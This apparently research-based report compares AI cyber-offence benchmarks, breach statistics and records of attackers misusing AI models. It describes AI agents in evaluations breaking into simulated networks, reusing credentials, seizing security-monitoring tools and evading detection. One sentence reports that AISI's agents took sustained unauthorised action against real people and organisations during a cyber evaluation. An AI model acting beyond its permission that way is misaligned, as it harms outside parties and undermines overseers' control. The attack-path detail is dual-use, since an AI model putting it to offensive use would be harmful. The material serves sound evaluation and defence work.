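Unlike AISI's ranges, those in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) include an AI agent that defends the network while another attacks it. In one scenario without the defender, the attacker needed 22 steps. It got in with a product's default credentials, moved through the network by reusing credentials it found, and failed in a direct attack on the server that controls the company's accounts. It then got control through the company's own security-monitoring tools.

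The defender made a large difference, but its success varied. In one experiment, it changed passwords in advance but left the default credentials on the monitoring tools unchanged. In one run, it noticed the attacker 32 minutes after the first scan and had fully contained it 16 minutes later. In one scenario, it blocked every attempt to steal credentials or move between machines, although the attacker could still carry out reconnaissance. The outcome depended largely on who controlled the passwords. Measuring only exploits would have missed most of this activity, and running the range without a defender would have overrated the attacker.

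*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, scores models on seven stages of an intrusion: reconnaissance, initial access, gaining a stable foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final objective. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models to reach the end unaided. When Booz Allen gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, which is software that directs a model and supplies it with tools, that model matched Mythos. Criminals can also build or buy a harness, so a low score for a model tested without one offers little reassurance about any of the seven stages.

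### Irregular's scenarios

The most direct answer to the critics is a benchmark from Irregular that includes employees. *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company starts from a real incident, identifies the decisions the attackers faced, and turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. The company then builds a new private environment around the tree, so that information about it can't be in the models' training data.

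Some scenarios contain recordings of meetings from which the model has to pick out login details. Others contain simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security and may fall for a made-up story. The networks have misconfigurations, outdated systems, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Together, these features cover nearly everything that happened to the machine-parts company, so if the phone-scam model could score well on any test, it would be this one.

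Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and Sol 27%. Astra also solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Its average success rate was 2.2 times Sol's, close to the ratio of 2.5 on FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of attacks on real software. So at least between these two models, the improvement wasn't confined to exploits, and the exploit tests weren't misleading about it.

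However, the 59% is an average over whole scenarios, so Astra could have got it by fooling every simulated employee or by avoiding them and looking for misconfigurations. The designers also have to decide how gullible the employees are. Irregular sensibly bases their reactions on security research about human behaviour, but a small change in how gullible they are could change the score a good deal. Designers don't have to make a similar choice when they test exploits against a real browser, because its difficulty is already fixed. Irregular admits that no simulation fully reproduces the human side of a real company.

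Irregular also wants the benchmark to show how far an attacker with few skills can get with a model's help. The published percentages measure only how often the model completes a scenario by itself.

### The flat evasion score

Irregular's Atomic Challenges test separate skills, in 22 short tasks. The average success rates were:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
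| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% |

Two of these are at the maximum, so they can't show further progress. The evasion score could still rise a lot, but Astra barely improved it, and Irregular doesn't explain why.

The results suggest that models have got much better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden. A plausible reason is that good feedback on evasion is harder to get. The result of an attempted exploit is clear at once, and developers can train a model on it. An intruder who trips a silent alarm may learn nothing until somebody cuts off the connection.

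Two hard evasion tasks could explain the numbers just as well. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two categories, so the two it never solved must both be evasion tasks. If there are five evasion tasks, the highest possible average with two unsolved is 60%, and 52% is already close to that. Sol may have failed the same two. Evasion skill could then improve steadily without affecting the score until a model became good enough to solve one of the hard tasks, and the average would jump.

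The two models might also have succeeded at different tasks and reached nearly the same average by chance. With so few tasks, the result is weak evidence that evasion will stay flat.

How much evasion matters depends on the victim's monitoring. AISI had models attack a test copy of its own cloud systems, and a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. A model that is bad at hiding can still do well against companies that have only the basic product or no monitoring at all. For a bank with analysts on duty overnight, the flat evasion score may be the most reassuring of Irregular's results, because even a perfect exploit is of limited use to an intruder who is removed within an hour.

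### Novices, chatbots and agents

Tests of models working alone can't show uplift. The research institute RAND looked for it in 2025 by giving people eight hours for a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security. The best chatbots available that August gave them no statistically significant advantage, and even with AI they almost never solved the harder challenges. The chatbots may still have helped, but RAND couldn't distinguish any help from chance.

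In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on two models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

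The title slightly overstates what the experiment showed, because RAND did not recruit new novices for the second round. It compared people who had chatbots with an agent run by researchers. The gap is small, since a novice would have to do little more than install the software and type a request. But RAND concedes that some people would find the installation daunting, and a novice might not recognise a stuck process or know which target to choose. An inexpensive trial with new participants would settle whether novices can run the agent themselves.

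Capture-the-flag challenges also mostly involve software flaws, so the study does little to correct the imbalance that critics complain about. It does, however, change where to draw the line between the classes of exploit. RAND points out that unskilled attackers used to depend on code written by better programmers, even for publicly known flaws. Now an agent can write and run that code on demand. Writing a new exploit for a known flaw therefore takes hardly more effort than copying one, which makes old, unpatched systems more attractive to attackers who used to rely on stolen passwords.

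RAND also saw one model continue an attack in a system that a different model had already broken into, which saved time and money. A company that removes an intruder without repairing the damage could be an easier target for the next one.

### Tests of deception

AISI studies fraud in a research programme separate from its cyber ranges. For *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive. They tested how far text-based models would help a criminal commit each one over a series of exchanges. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports 14 models and 20,000 evaluations. AISI found that the models gave little practical help, though "uncensored"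 downloadable models posed more risk than closed models with safeguards.

The low fraud scores give some support to the evaluators who concentrate on exploits, since leaving fraud out of the cyber tests matters little if models hardly help with it. But those scores may partly reflect refusals, because AISI tested the closed models with their safeguards on. It switched safeguards off for Zero Energy, so refusals didn't lower the cyber scores. Comparing the two sets of scores directly would therefore exaggerate the difference between what models can do in the two areas.

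The work also dates from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and covers only text, whereas a criminal who phones an accounts clerk needs a voice. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions research suggesting that listeners mistake AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time, and says criminals have already used cloned voices to get victims to transfer money. The 80% figure suggests that the voice itself is no longer much of an obstacle, but it doesn't measure how often a listener will hand over a password, which also depends on the caller's story, how the caller answers awkward questions and whether the company has told its staff never to share passwords.

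Microsoft's figure for clicks on AI-generated phishing emails has a similar limit. A trial that could inform a capability threshold would compare phishing by the new model, the previous model and a competent human, and count how many people in each group gave up a working login. If the new model added almost nothing, that would justify leaving deception out of the next round of tests.

AISI lists its fraud work under "Societal Resilience" and Zero Energy under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems". A call asking a clerk for a network password could therefore be left out of both teams' work, just as it could be left out of both the manipulation and cyber categories in Google's policy and the EU code.

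### What evaluators still seldom test

Critics often mention cloud permissions as a gap in evaluations, which AISI has partly filled. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI spent two weeks letting models look for weaknesses in the test copy of its research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. For under £150, one of them found a five-step route to other researchers' data that needed no action from the victims. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought that a routine review would probably have missed it.

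That is impressive for a mundane attack path, and arguably more alarming than an expensive browser exploit, because so many organisations rent the same kind of cloud service. But the exercise was a one-off on a single system, and AISI fixed the weaknesses it found, so nobody can run the next model on the same task and compare. The models' written reports also needed a lot of checking. When the models only read the source code, many of the problems they rated "high" or "critical" turned out to be minor or unusable, so counting such reports would be a bad way to score models.

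For the other techniques on the critics' list, the nearest tests leave out something important:

| Technique | Nearest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing cloud permissions | AISI's exercise on its own platform | A repeatable score, other organisations' systems |
| Deceiving employees or a helpdesk | CyScenarioBench's simulated employees | Real people, a separate score for deception |
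| Staying hidden from a security team | Irregular's evasion tasks, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Human defenders |
| Attacking many organisations at once | AISI's costs per run | Any count of victims |

Irregular's private scenarios may well include helpdesk deception, since its simulated employees have different roles, but outsiders have no result for it. Evaluators have good reason to prefer simulated people for such tests, beyond the difficulty of recruiting real ones. AISI disclosed this year that its agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cyber evaluation, so it is unlikely to let its models phone real people soon.

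AISI's summaries of The Last Ones and Irregular's account of CyScenarioBench don't mention credential stuffing, though developers may test it privately. A range with 20 machines is a poor place to test it, because the attack is only worthwhile against services with huge numbers of users. Ordinary scripts have done it for years, so evaluators would learn little from testing whether a model can type passwords into a form, even if many breaches begin that way. An AI model might help an attacker get past checks for automated logins, or decide which of 10,000 stolen accounts are worth anything, and those would be reasonable things to test.

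## Breach statistics: how attackers get in and what it costs

Stolen passwords are no longer the most common way in, according to most of the large annual breach reports. Verizon traces 31% of breaches to the exploitation of software flaws and 13% to credential abuse, which used to lead its list. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, attributes 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 to exploits, which have led its list for six years. IBM's figure for exploits is 40%, according to Security Boulevard's *IBM X-Force Report Surfaces Increased Exploitation of Public-Facing Apps* (2026). The exception is Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which attributes 65% of initial access to identity-based techniques. That label presumably covers both stolen logins and the deception attackers use to get them.

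The nearest equivalent in Verizon's data is phishing, pretexting and credential abuse, which total 35%. Unit 42's figure is almost twice as high, so critics and defenders of exploit tests can each choose a report that supports their view.

| Report | Cases | Exploitation | Deception | Stolen or guessed logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches from almost a hundred contributors | 31% | Phishing 16%, pretexting 6% | 13% |
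| Mandiant | Its own investigations, where it could identify the way in | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% | 9% |
| IBM | Its own incidents | 40% | – | 32% |
| Unit 42 | Its own incidents | – | Part of the 65% | Part of the 65% |

### Why the reports disagree

Incident responders only see the victims who call them. Mandiant's results for different parts of its own caseload vary nearly as much as the four reports do:

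| Mandiant's cases in 2025 | Exploits | Most common other way in |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | Voice phishing, 11% |
| Ransomware | 27% | Another attacker's earlier break-in, 30% |
| Cloud | 6% | Voice phishing, 23% |
| Americas | 28% | Voice phishing, 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 51% | Email phishing, 12% |
| Japan and Asia-Pacific | 33% | Stolen credentials, 23% |

A firm that handled mostly cloud cases would get results much closer to Unit 42's. The figures also vary widely from year to year. In Japan and Asia-Pacific, exploits accounted for 64% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The drop more likely reflects a few big campaigns in 2024, or a different set of clients, than such a large change in attackers' habits.

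Verizon pools many sources to avoid this problem, but its sources change too. For the 2026 report, it added contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data from major extortion and espionage campaigns. Exploitation rose from 20% of breaches to 31% in the same edition. Large extortion campaigns often use one flaw against hundreds of organisations, so some of that rise may come from the expanded collection. Verizon warns in general terms that changes in its contributors affect its results.

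Categories change as well. Verizon's share for credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but about a third of that drop came from a change in how it classifies breaches. This year it began to track pretexting as a separate way in, although it overlaps with credential abuse. Without that change, the share for credential abuse would have been 16%. An analyst could file the phone call to the accounts clerk under either category, because the caller used a made-up story to get a password and then logged in with it.

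IBM's category is harder to interpret. IBM (2026) attributes the 44% rise in attacks through public-facing applications largely to missing authentication controls and to flaws that attackers found with AI. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) attributes the same rise to attacks on software supply chains. If an application lets anyone in without a login, its code may be flawed, or its owner may have forgotten to turn the login on, in which case the attack is misconfiguration abuse. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE identifier (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), so its 32% and IBM's 40% measure somewhat different things.

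The largest difference comes from counting only the first step of each breach. Credential abuse starts 13% of the breaches in Verizon's data but occurs somewhere in 39% of them, which puts it back at the top of the list. A company that wants to know how attackers first get in can use the 13%, but the 39% better reflects which skills an attacker needs. It is therefore probably the better guide for an evaluator deciding what to test, and it supports the critics.

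What counts as the first step of an attack can also depend on which attacker one starts with. Mandiant uses "prior compromise" for cases where one group takes over access that another has already gained. This was the way in for 10% of its cases overall and 30% of its ransomware cases. In the ransomware cases, the earlier group had most often used a web compromise, such as a malicious advert or a hacked website. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary of the findings, Kutscher (2026) puts the median time between the two groups at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The victim experiences a single attack, but the category records the handover rather than how the attack began.

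Missing evidence also shifts cases between categories. Mandiant says its "stolen credentials" category typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with valid details. UNC5221, an espionage group Mandiant tracks, exploited flaws in VPN devices, which give staff remote access to a network. The group copied passwords from the devices' configuration files and then logged in with them. If the logs of the exploit had disappeared, an investigator would have seen only the login.

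### What the other 69% contains

Exploits began 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and phishing, pretexting and credential abuse together began 35%. The other 34% fall outside these four main categories, so subtracting 31% from 100% doesn't show that 69% of breaches began in some mundane way. SecurityWeek's *No Exploits Required* makes a similar subtraction with Google's 32%.

Mandiant's longer list gives some idea of what they might be. Of its cases, 68% didn't begin with an exploit. Voice phishing, stolen credentials and email phishing account for 26 percentage points of that share. Prior compromise (10), web compromise (8), insiders (6) and third-party compromise (5) account for another 29, and the last 13 are a mixture. Some of these were mundane. Criminals bribed employees for their logins, and most of the insiders were North Koreans who had got IT jobs under false or stolen identities.

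Some breaches attributed to other vectors may also have involved an exploit. If an attacker breaks into a software supplier with a novel exploit and uses that access to reach the supplier's customers, each customer's case counts as a third-party compromise. Mandiant also puts SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, among the miscellaneous vectors. SQL injection exploits a software flaw, but a flaw in a company's own website normally has no CVE identifier. An attacker who finds such a flaw has arguably written a novel exploit, but it is not counted as one in the statistics.

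The 31% is not a clean category either, because it includes copied exploits, which are as mundane as leaked passwords. Verizon also excludes some of the most ordinary breaches from both the 31% and the 69%. These are breaches caused by an employee's error, such as publishing a database by mistake, or by an employee's misuse of access, and together they make up about a tenth of all breaches in its data. If Verizon had included them, exploitation would have accounted for about 28% of breaches.

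At least 35% of the breaches in Verizon's sample began with deception or credential abuse. The total share that began with mundane methods is certainly higher, but how much higher depends on how many of the exploits were copies of existing ones.

### Known flaws and slow patching

Exploitation is more common in some industries than the theory about well-defended targets would suggest. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives these figures:

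| Industry | Exploitation | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Factories rank near the top for the share of breaches that involve exploits, and banks rank near the bottom. The theory that attackers turn to exploits mainly when a victim has closed off the easier routes would predict the opposite. The most likely explanation is that factories run old software that they seldom update, so attackers can use exploits that stopped working on banks long ago. A high share of exploits may therefore be a sign of weak defences rather than skilled attackers. This doesn't refute the theory, which concerned novel exploits, but it shows that we can learn little about them from the overall share.

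Verizon's patching data make this explanation plausible. Organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. This was partly because the median organisation had 16 flaws from the US government's catalogue to fix, up from 11.

Verizon also tracked each instance of these flaws over time, counting the same flaw on 100 machines as 100 instances. In 2025, 35% of instances (184 million) were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% seemed unlikely to be fixed soon.

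The share of vulnerability instances still open a week after detection stayed between 60% and 70% over four years, however mature the organisations were. Verizon wonders whether there is a limit to how fast companies can patch. If there is, an attacker who has an exploit on the day a patch comes out will find most targets still vulnerable a week later, even if companies try harder.

Attackers don't have to be so quick, however. Of the 1,526 flaws in the government's catalogue in February 2026, 991 had shown signs of exploitation during the previous year. Nearly half of those were under almost constant attack, with activity on 96% of days on average. Only a fifth of these had entered the public record in 2024 or 2025, so organisations had had about two years' notice of the rest.

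These are detected attempts, and a single automated script can make thousands of them without a single success, so they are better evidence of what attackers try than of what succeeds. Still, attackers who try the same old flaw every day of the year presumably find that it works often enough to be worthwhile.

Attackers eventually drop most exploits. Verizon modelled the chance that a flaw would be attacked again within the next 30 days, given how long it had been quiet. The chance fell by about half after 30 quiet days, by half again at 90 days and again at around nine months. After a year, a flaw was no more likely to be attacked than one that nobody had ever exploited. Verizon thinks this is because attackers can write and maintain only so many exploits at a time, and it points out that AI could remove this limit. Old flaws that attackers have abandoned would then become dangerous again,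 without anyone having to discover a new one.

### How many of the exploits are new

Mandiant reports that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers were using the flaw before the patch existed. These figures make it look as though nearly every exploit is now novel.

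The average time from patch to first exploitation can be negative even if most exploits come after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, although nine of the ten exploits came after the patch. The large fall in the average since 2018 shows that defenders clearly have less time than they used to, but we can't tell from the average what share of exploits are new.

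Direct counts give a lower figure. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public. Google's analysts had counted 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so the number has been fairly stable. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025 (*State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). Attackers had used 256 of them (28.96%) on or before the day the flaw's CVE entry appeared.

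VulnCheck's figure is nearly three times Google's, partly because it measures something broader. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) explains, some makers announce a flaw and attackers exploit it before its CVE entry appears. Such a flaw was already public when the attack came, so it isn't a zero-day. VulnCheck also covers a lot of minor software, including WordPress plug-ins. Its 29% is best treated as an upper limit for the share of newly exploited flaws that were unknown when attacked. Using a different list, Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* similarly finds that known flaws make up more than 80% of those exploited over four years.

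The count for the first half of 2026 is slightly lower. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's follow-up, reports 495 newly exploited flaws, with 23.43% under attack by the day of the CVE entry. VulnCheck also breaks them down by age:

| Age of the flaw's CVE entry at first known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet published, or less than a day | 116 | 23% |
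| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

About 61% of the flaws had been public for more than a month before anyone saw an attack on them. Somebody still had to write each exploit, so many of these cases belong to the middle class. Half of OpenAI's automated tests for Astra measure that class.

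### Flaws and victims

Each flaw counts once in all these figures, whether attackers used it against three organisations or three thousand, so the share of *breaches* that began with a novel exploit could be quite different.

Mandiant's cases suggest it could be higher. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers had exploited all three before a patch existed. In the Oracle case, a group using the name CL0P stole documents from many companies and later emailed their executives to demand money. The malware it planted on Oracle servers was the most common in Mandiant's investigations that year, appearing in 3.2% of them. If all of those cases began with the Oracle flaw, that flaw alone accounts for at least a tenth of Mandiant's exploit cases.

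However, a flaw is no longer a zero-day once a patch is out. Google's analysts linked six groups to the SAP and Microsoft flaws before the patches and another nine afterwards. Those nine were exploiting known flaws, even though both flaws would appear on a list of zero-days.

The same distinction probably explains why two figures on ransomware seem to conflict. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws it connects with ransomware were first discovered because someone was exploiting them as zero-days. Charrier and colleagues at Google found only two zero-days in operations that led to ransomware that year. A spy agency could exploit a flaw before it was patched, and a ransomware gang could start using it afterward. VulnCheck's percentage would include that flaw, but Google's count would not.

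If breaches follow the same pattern as flaws, novel exploits start roughly 7% to 9% of breaches (VulnCheck's 23% to 29% of Verizon's 31%). This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, since mass campaigns like CL0P's raise the true figure and years of copied attacks on old flaws lower it. Even at 15%, novel exploits would start fewer than half as many breaches as deception and credential abuse. At 4%, they would still be twice as common as in the invented country used earlier to show how rare attacks can dominate the harm that AI adds.

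The most common targets of real novel exploits also differ from the software in developers' tests. Those tests focus heavily on browsers, but Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, a historic low. Products for businesses accounted for 48%, and about half of those were security and networking products. Operating systems accounted for 44%, so the tests on the Linux kernel are closer to real attacks.

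Errors in how programs handle memory, which ExploitBench and Anthropic's tests concentrate on, made up roughly 35% of the flaws. Business appliances often fell to simpler mistakes, such as a login check that an attacker could skip. Charrier and colleagues think browser makers' defences are working, though they suspect attackers have also become better at hiding. Either way, evaluators could make exploit tests more realistic, without giving them less weight, by including fewer browsers and more VPN gateways and business software.

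### Has AI increased exploitation yet?

The number of newly published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. They had exploited one of the 126 published flaws he traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

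This fits Saxe's prediction that making flaws easier to find would not lead directly to a surge in attacks. It also fits the hope that defenders benefit most from the new tools, since somebody reported the flaws on these lists. But the lists can't include a flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. The exploitation rates aren't final either. Most flaws in the age table had been public for more than a month before the first known attack, so some flaws published in the spring of 2026 will appear on the list later.

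The median time from a flaw's CVE entry to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Garrity does not attribute this to AI, and the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has barely changed since 2024. If AI is the cause, it seems to be speeding up attacks on flaws that are already several months old. That would increase the harm from known flaws, and the increase would not show up in a count of zero-days.

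### What breaches cost

The largest loss figure in this debate is the FBI's total for internet crime in 2025, $20.9 billion, but much of that loss did not involve breaking into computers. Of the $16.6 billion in losses the FBI reported for 2024, investment fraud accounted for about $6.6 billion and business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending money to the wrong account, for about $2.8 billion. Ransomware accounted for $12.5 million.

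That last number is far too low to use. The FBI notes that it leaves out the costs of lost business, wages, equipment and repairs, and that some victims report no loss at all. UnitedHealth alone reported losing about 250 times as much in the same year, putting the 2024 cost of the ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, at $3.1 billion.

The FBI totals show that deception can cause billions of dollars in losses without any intrusion. They are less useful for setting the weights of cyber tests, because they would give ransomware almost no weight. A developer also has to decide whether to treat phone scams that end in a bank transfer as a cyber risk or as fraud, and that choice determines how several billion dollars in annual losses are classified.

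Ransom payments also understate the damage. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches. The median payment was $139,875, down from $150,000, and 69% of victims paid nothing. But a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of production, as the invented machine-parts company did. Multiplying the median by the number of paying victims wouldn't even give the total paid in ransom, because a few very large payments can exceed all the small ones combined.

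In Mandiant's ransomware cases, attackers got in by guessing passwords 20% of the time and by using stolen credentials another 10%, which together is slightly more than the 27% for exploits. Password guessing takes almost no skill, and CVE-Bench blocks it as a shortcut. The exploits in these cases were often old as well. One group behind Akira, the ransomware Mandiant saw most often, gets in through known flaws in devices at the edge of a company's network.

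Very costly incidents have begun in all of these ways:

| Incident | Way in | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen login | $3.1 billion in its first year |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Impersonation | About £300 million in lost profit, on the company's early estimate |
| Equifax, 2017 | Known-flaw exploit | About $1.4 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Known-flaw exploit that spread by itself | More than $4 billion across all victims |
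| MOVEit, 2023 | Novel exploit | Data from more than 2,700 organisations, no reliable total |

UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. The chairman of Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, told members of parliament that an attacker had got in by impersonating another person. By contrast, the CL0P gang exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit before its maker had a patch, and later did the same with Oracle's software.

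These cases weaken the earlier invented example's assumption that an incident costs $5 million with a novel exploit and $1 million otherwise. The largest loss by a single company in this table, Change Healthcare's, came from a stolen login. The breach was so expensive because hospitals and pharmacies across the US depended on the company, and a novel exploit would have done the same damage.

A few disasters don't show what the average incident costs, however. Many more breaches begin with passwords than with novel exploits, so a record loss is more likely to come from a password even if the typical password breach is cheap. MOVEit also shows that a novel exploit can reach thousands of victims within days, before any of them could have installed a patch. A single stolen password rarely affects that many, unless it belongs to a supplier that many companies use.

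None of these incidents caused anywhere near the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer that cares only about damage on that scale has no example on any of the paths, so it has to reason about what a much more capable attacker might do.

Financial losses are also a poor measure of what most novel exploits are used to do. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, than to any other kind of user. They linked at least ten more to Chinese espionage groups. Financially motivated groups used nine, nearly twice as many as in 2024 but still a minority.

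Loss statistics understate the harm from novel exploits, probably by more than they understate the harm from ransomware. When a government reads a journalist's messages, or spies copy a company's designs, nobody files an insurance claim for the full damage. Some of the harm also comes later. In one Chinese campaign, spies targeted technology companies' development material, which could help them find more flaws in those companies' products. This undercounting is a fair argument for the present tests, although nobody can say how much weight on novel exploits it justifies.

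### What the statistics miss

Breach statistics include only breaches that someone has discovered, and attackers who want money often reveal themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and the median espionage case in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for 122 days.

Devices at the edge of a network make the problem worse because they usually can't run security software. Kutscher reports that intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. By the time such a company finds the intruder, it no longer has the logs that would show how the intruder got in. Mandiant calculates its percentages only from cases with a known way in, so they exclude these intrusions. Charrier and colleagues likewise think their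 count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is too low.

Those gaps hide exploits, but other gaps hide mundane attacks. A small company that loses $20,000 to a scam is unlikely to hire Mandiant and may be too embarrassed to tell the police. Incident-response firms mostly see clients who can afford them, and these organisations are also the most likely to require a second login check. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so neither side can safely claim that complete data would favour its position.

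The more serious limitation is the age of the data. Verizon's latest data end on 31 October 2025, and Mandiant's end two months later. Anthropic first gave outside organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The annual reports can therefore provide the current number of incidents for estimating added harm, but not the increase that the strongest models will cause. VulnCheck's 2026 figures cover less than three months of Mythos Preview's availability, and they count flaws rather than breaches.

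Breach data will continue to lag behind attackers' use of AI. Verizon's 2027 report will cover November 2025 to October 2026, so if attackers began using models as capable as Astra in September 2026, only the last two months of its data would show any effect.

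## Records of how attackers use AI models

AI developers can see misuse long before it appears in a breach report, because attackers' requests pass through their systems. The most detailed record so far is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

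Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts that year. Guru and colleagues chose these 832 because they knew enough about each one to work out which techniques its owner had used. Automated systems and human investigators had flagged the accounts. The team summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques to entries in ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

| What the account's owner used the model for | Share of accounts |
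|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities (nearly always malware) | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with code they could prepare before an attack. Far fewer used the model to make decisions inside a victim's network. Attacks on Windows domains and cloud infrastructure, which are common in real intrusions, were fairly rare.

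The choice of tool probably explains some of this. Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, a coding agent, so it isn't surprising that their owners mostly wanted code. An attacker who has bought a working password doesn't need a coding agent to log in. The table therefore shows where attackers wanted this kind of help, which may be quite different from what they do most often. CSIS cites a finding that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, but Verizon found malware in 63% of breaches, so the sources clearly count different things.

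Evasion ranks first in the table, and developers' tests mostly leave it out. But much of the evasion work was simple, such as re-encoding a file so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Evaluators would learn little from testing this if every recent model can already do it. Staying hidden from a security team for a week is much harder, so a test of that would be more useful.

### How the risk score works

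Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the user, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

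Claude grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and tools used. The impact score combines the output of safety classifiers (automated systems that flag harmful activity) with investigators' judgement.

Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose an account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, because its owner has written working malware but there is no sign of a victim. Multiplying would give zero, while adding gives 60. This makes sense for a company that wants to catch people before they attack anyone. But an account can score up to 70 without any points for impact, and the average account scored only 46.8. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

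In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Almost all of the change was from low to medium, so the rise doesn't show that attackers became far more dangerous. Verizon used 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts, and reports that fewer than 1% of them were rated high or critical.

A modest change in scores could also produce that rise, because so many accounts were close to the line between low and medium. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an increase of about six points in the average would be enough to produce it.

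Attackers' techniques changed little between the two halves of the year, and the median account used the model for 16 techniques in both. Looking up accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9% more common and phishing 8.6% less common, which suggests a slow drift towards work inside networks. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, about 94 more reached medium risk in the second half. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement (going from machine to machine) all year, so lateral movement can't explain the whole rise. Guru and colleagues also concede that better detection may have contributed. The drift is probably real, but the jump from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts reaching medium risk likely exaggerates it.

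### What marked the highest-risk accounts

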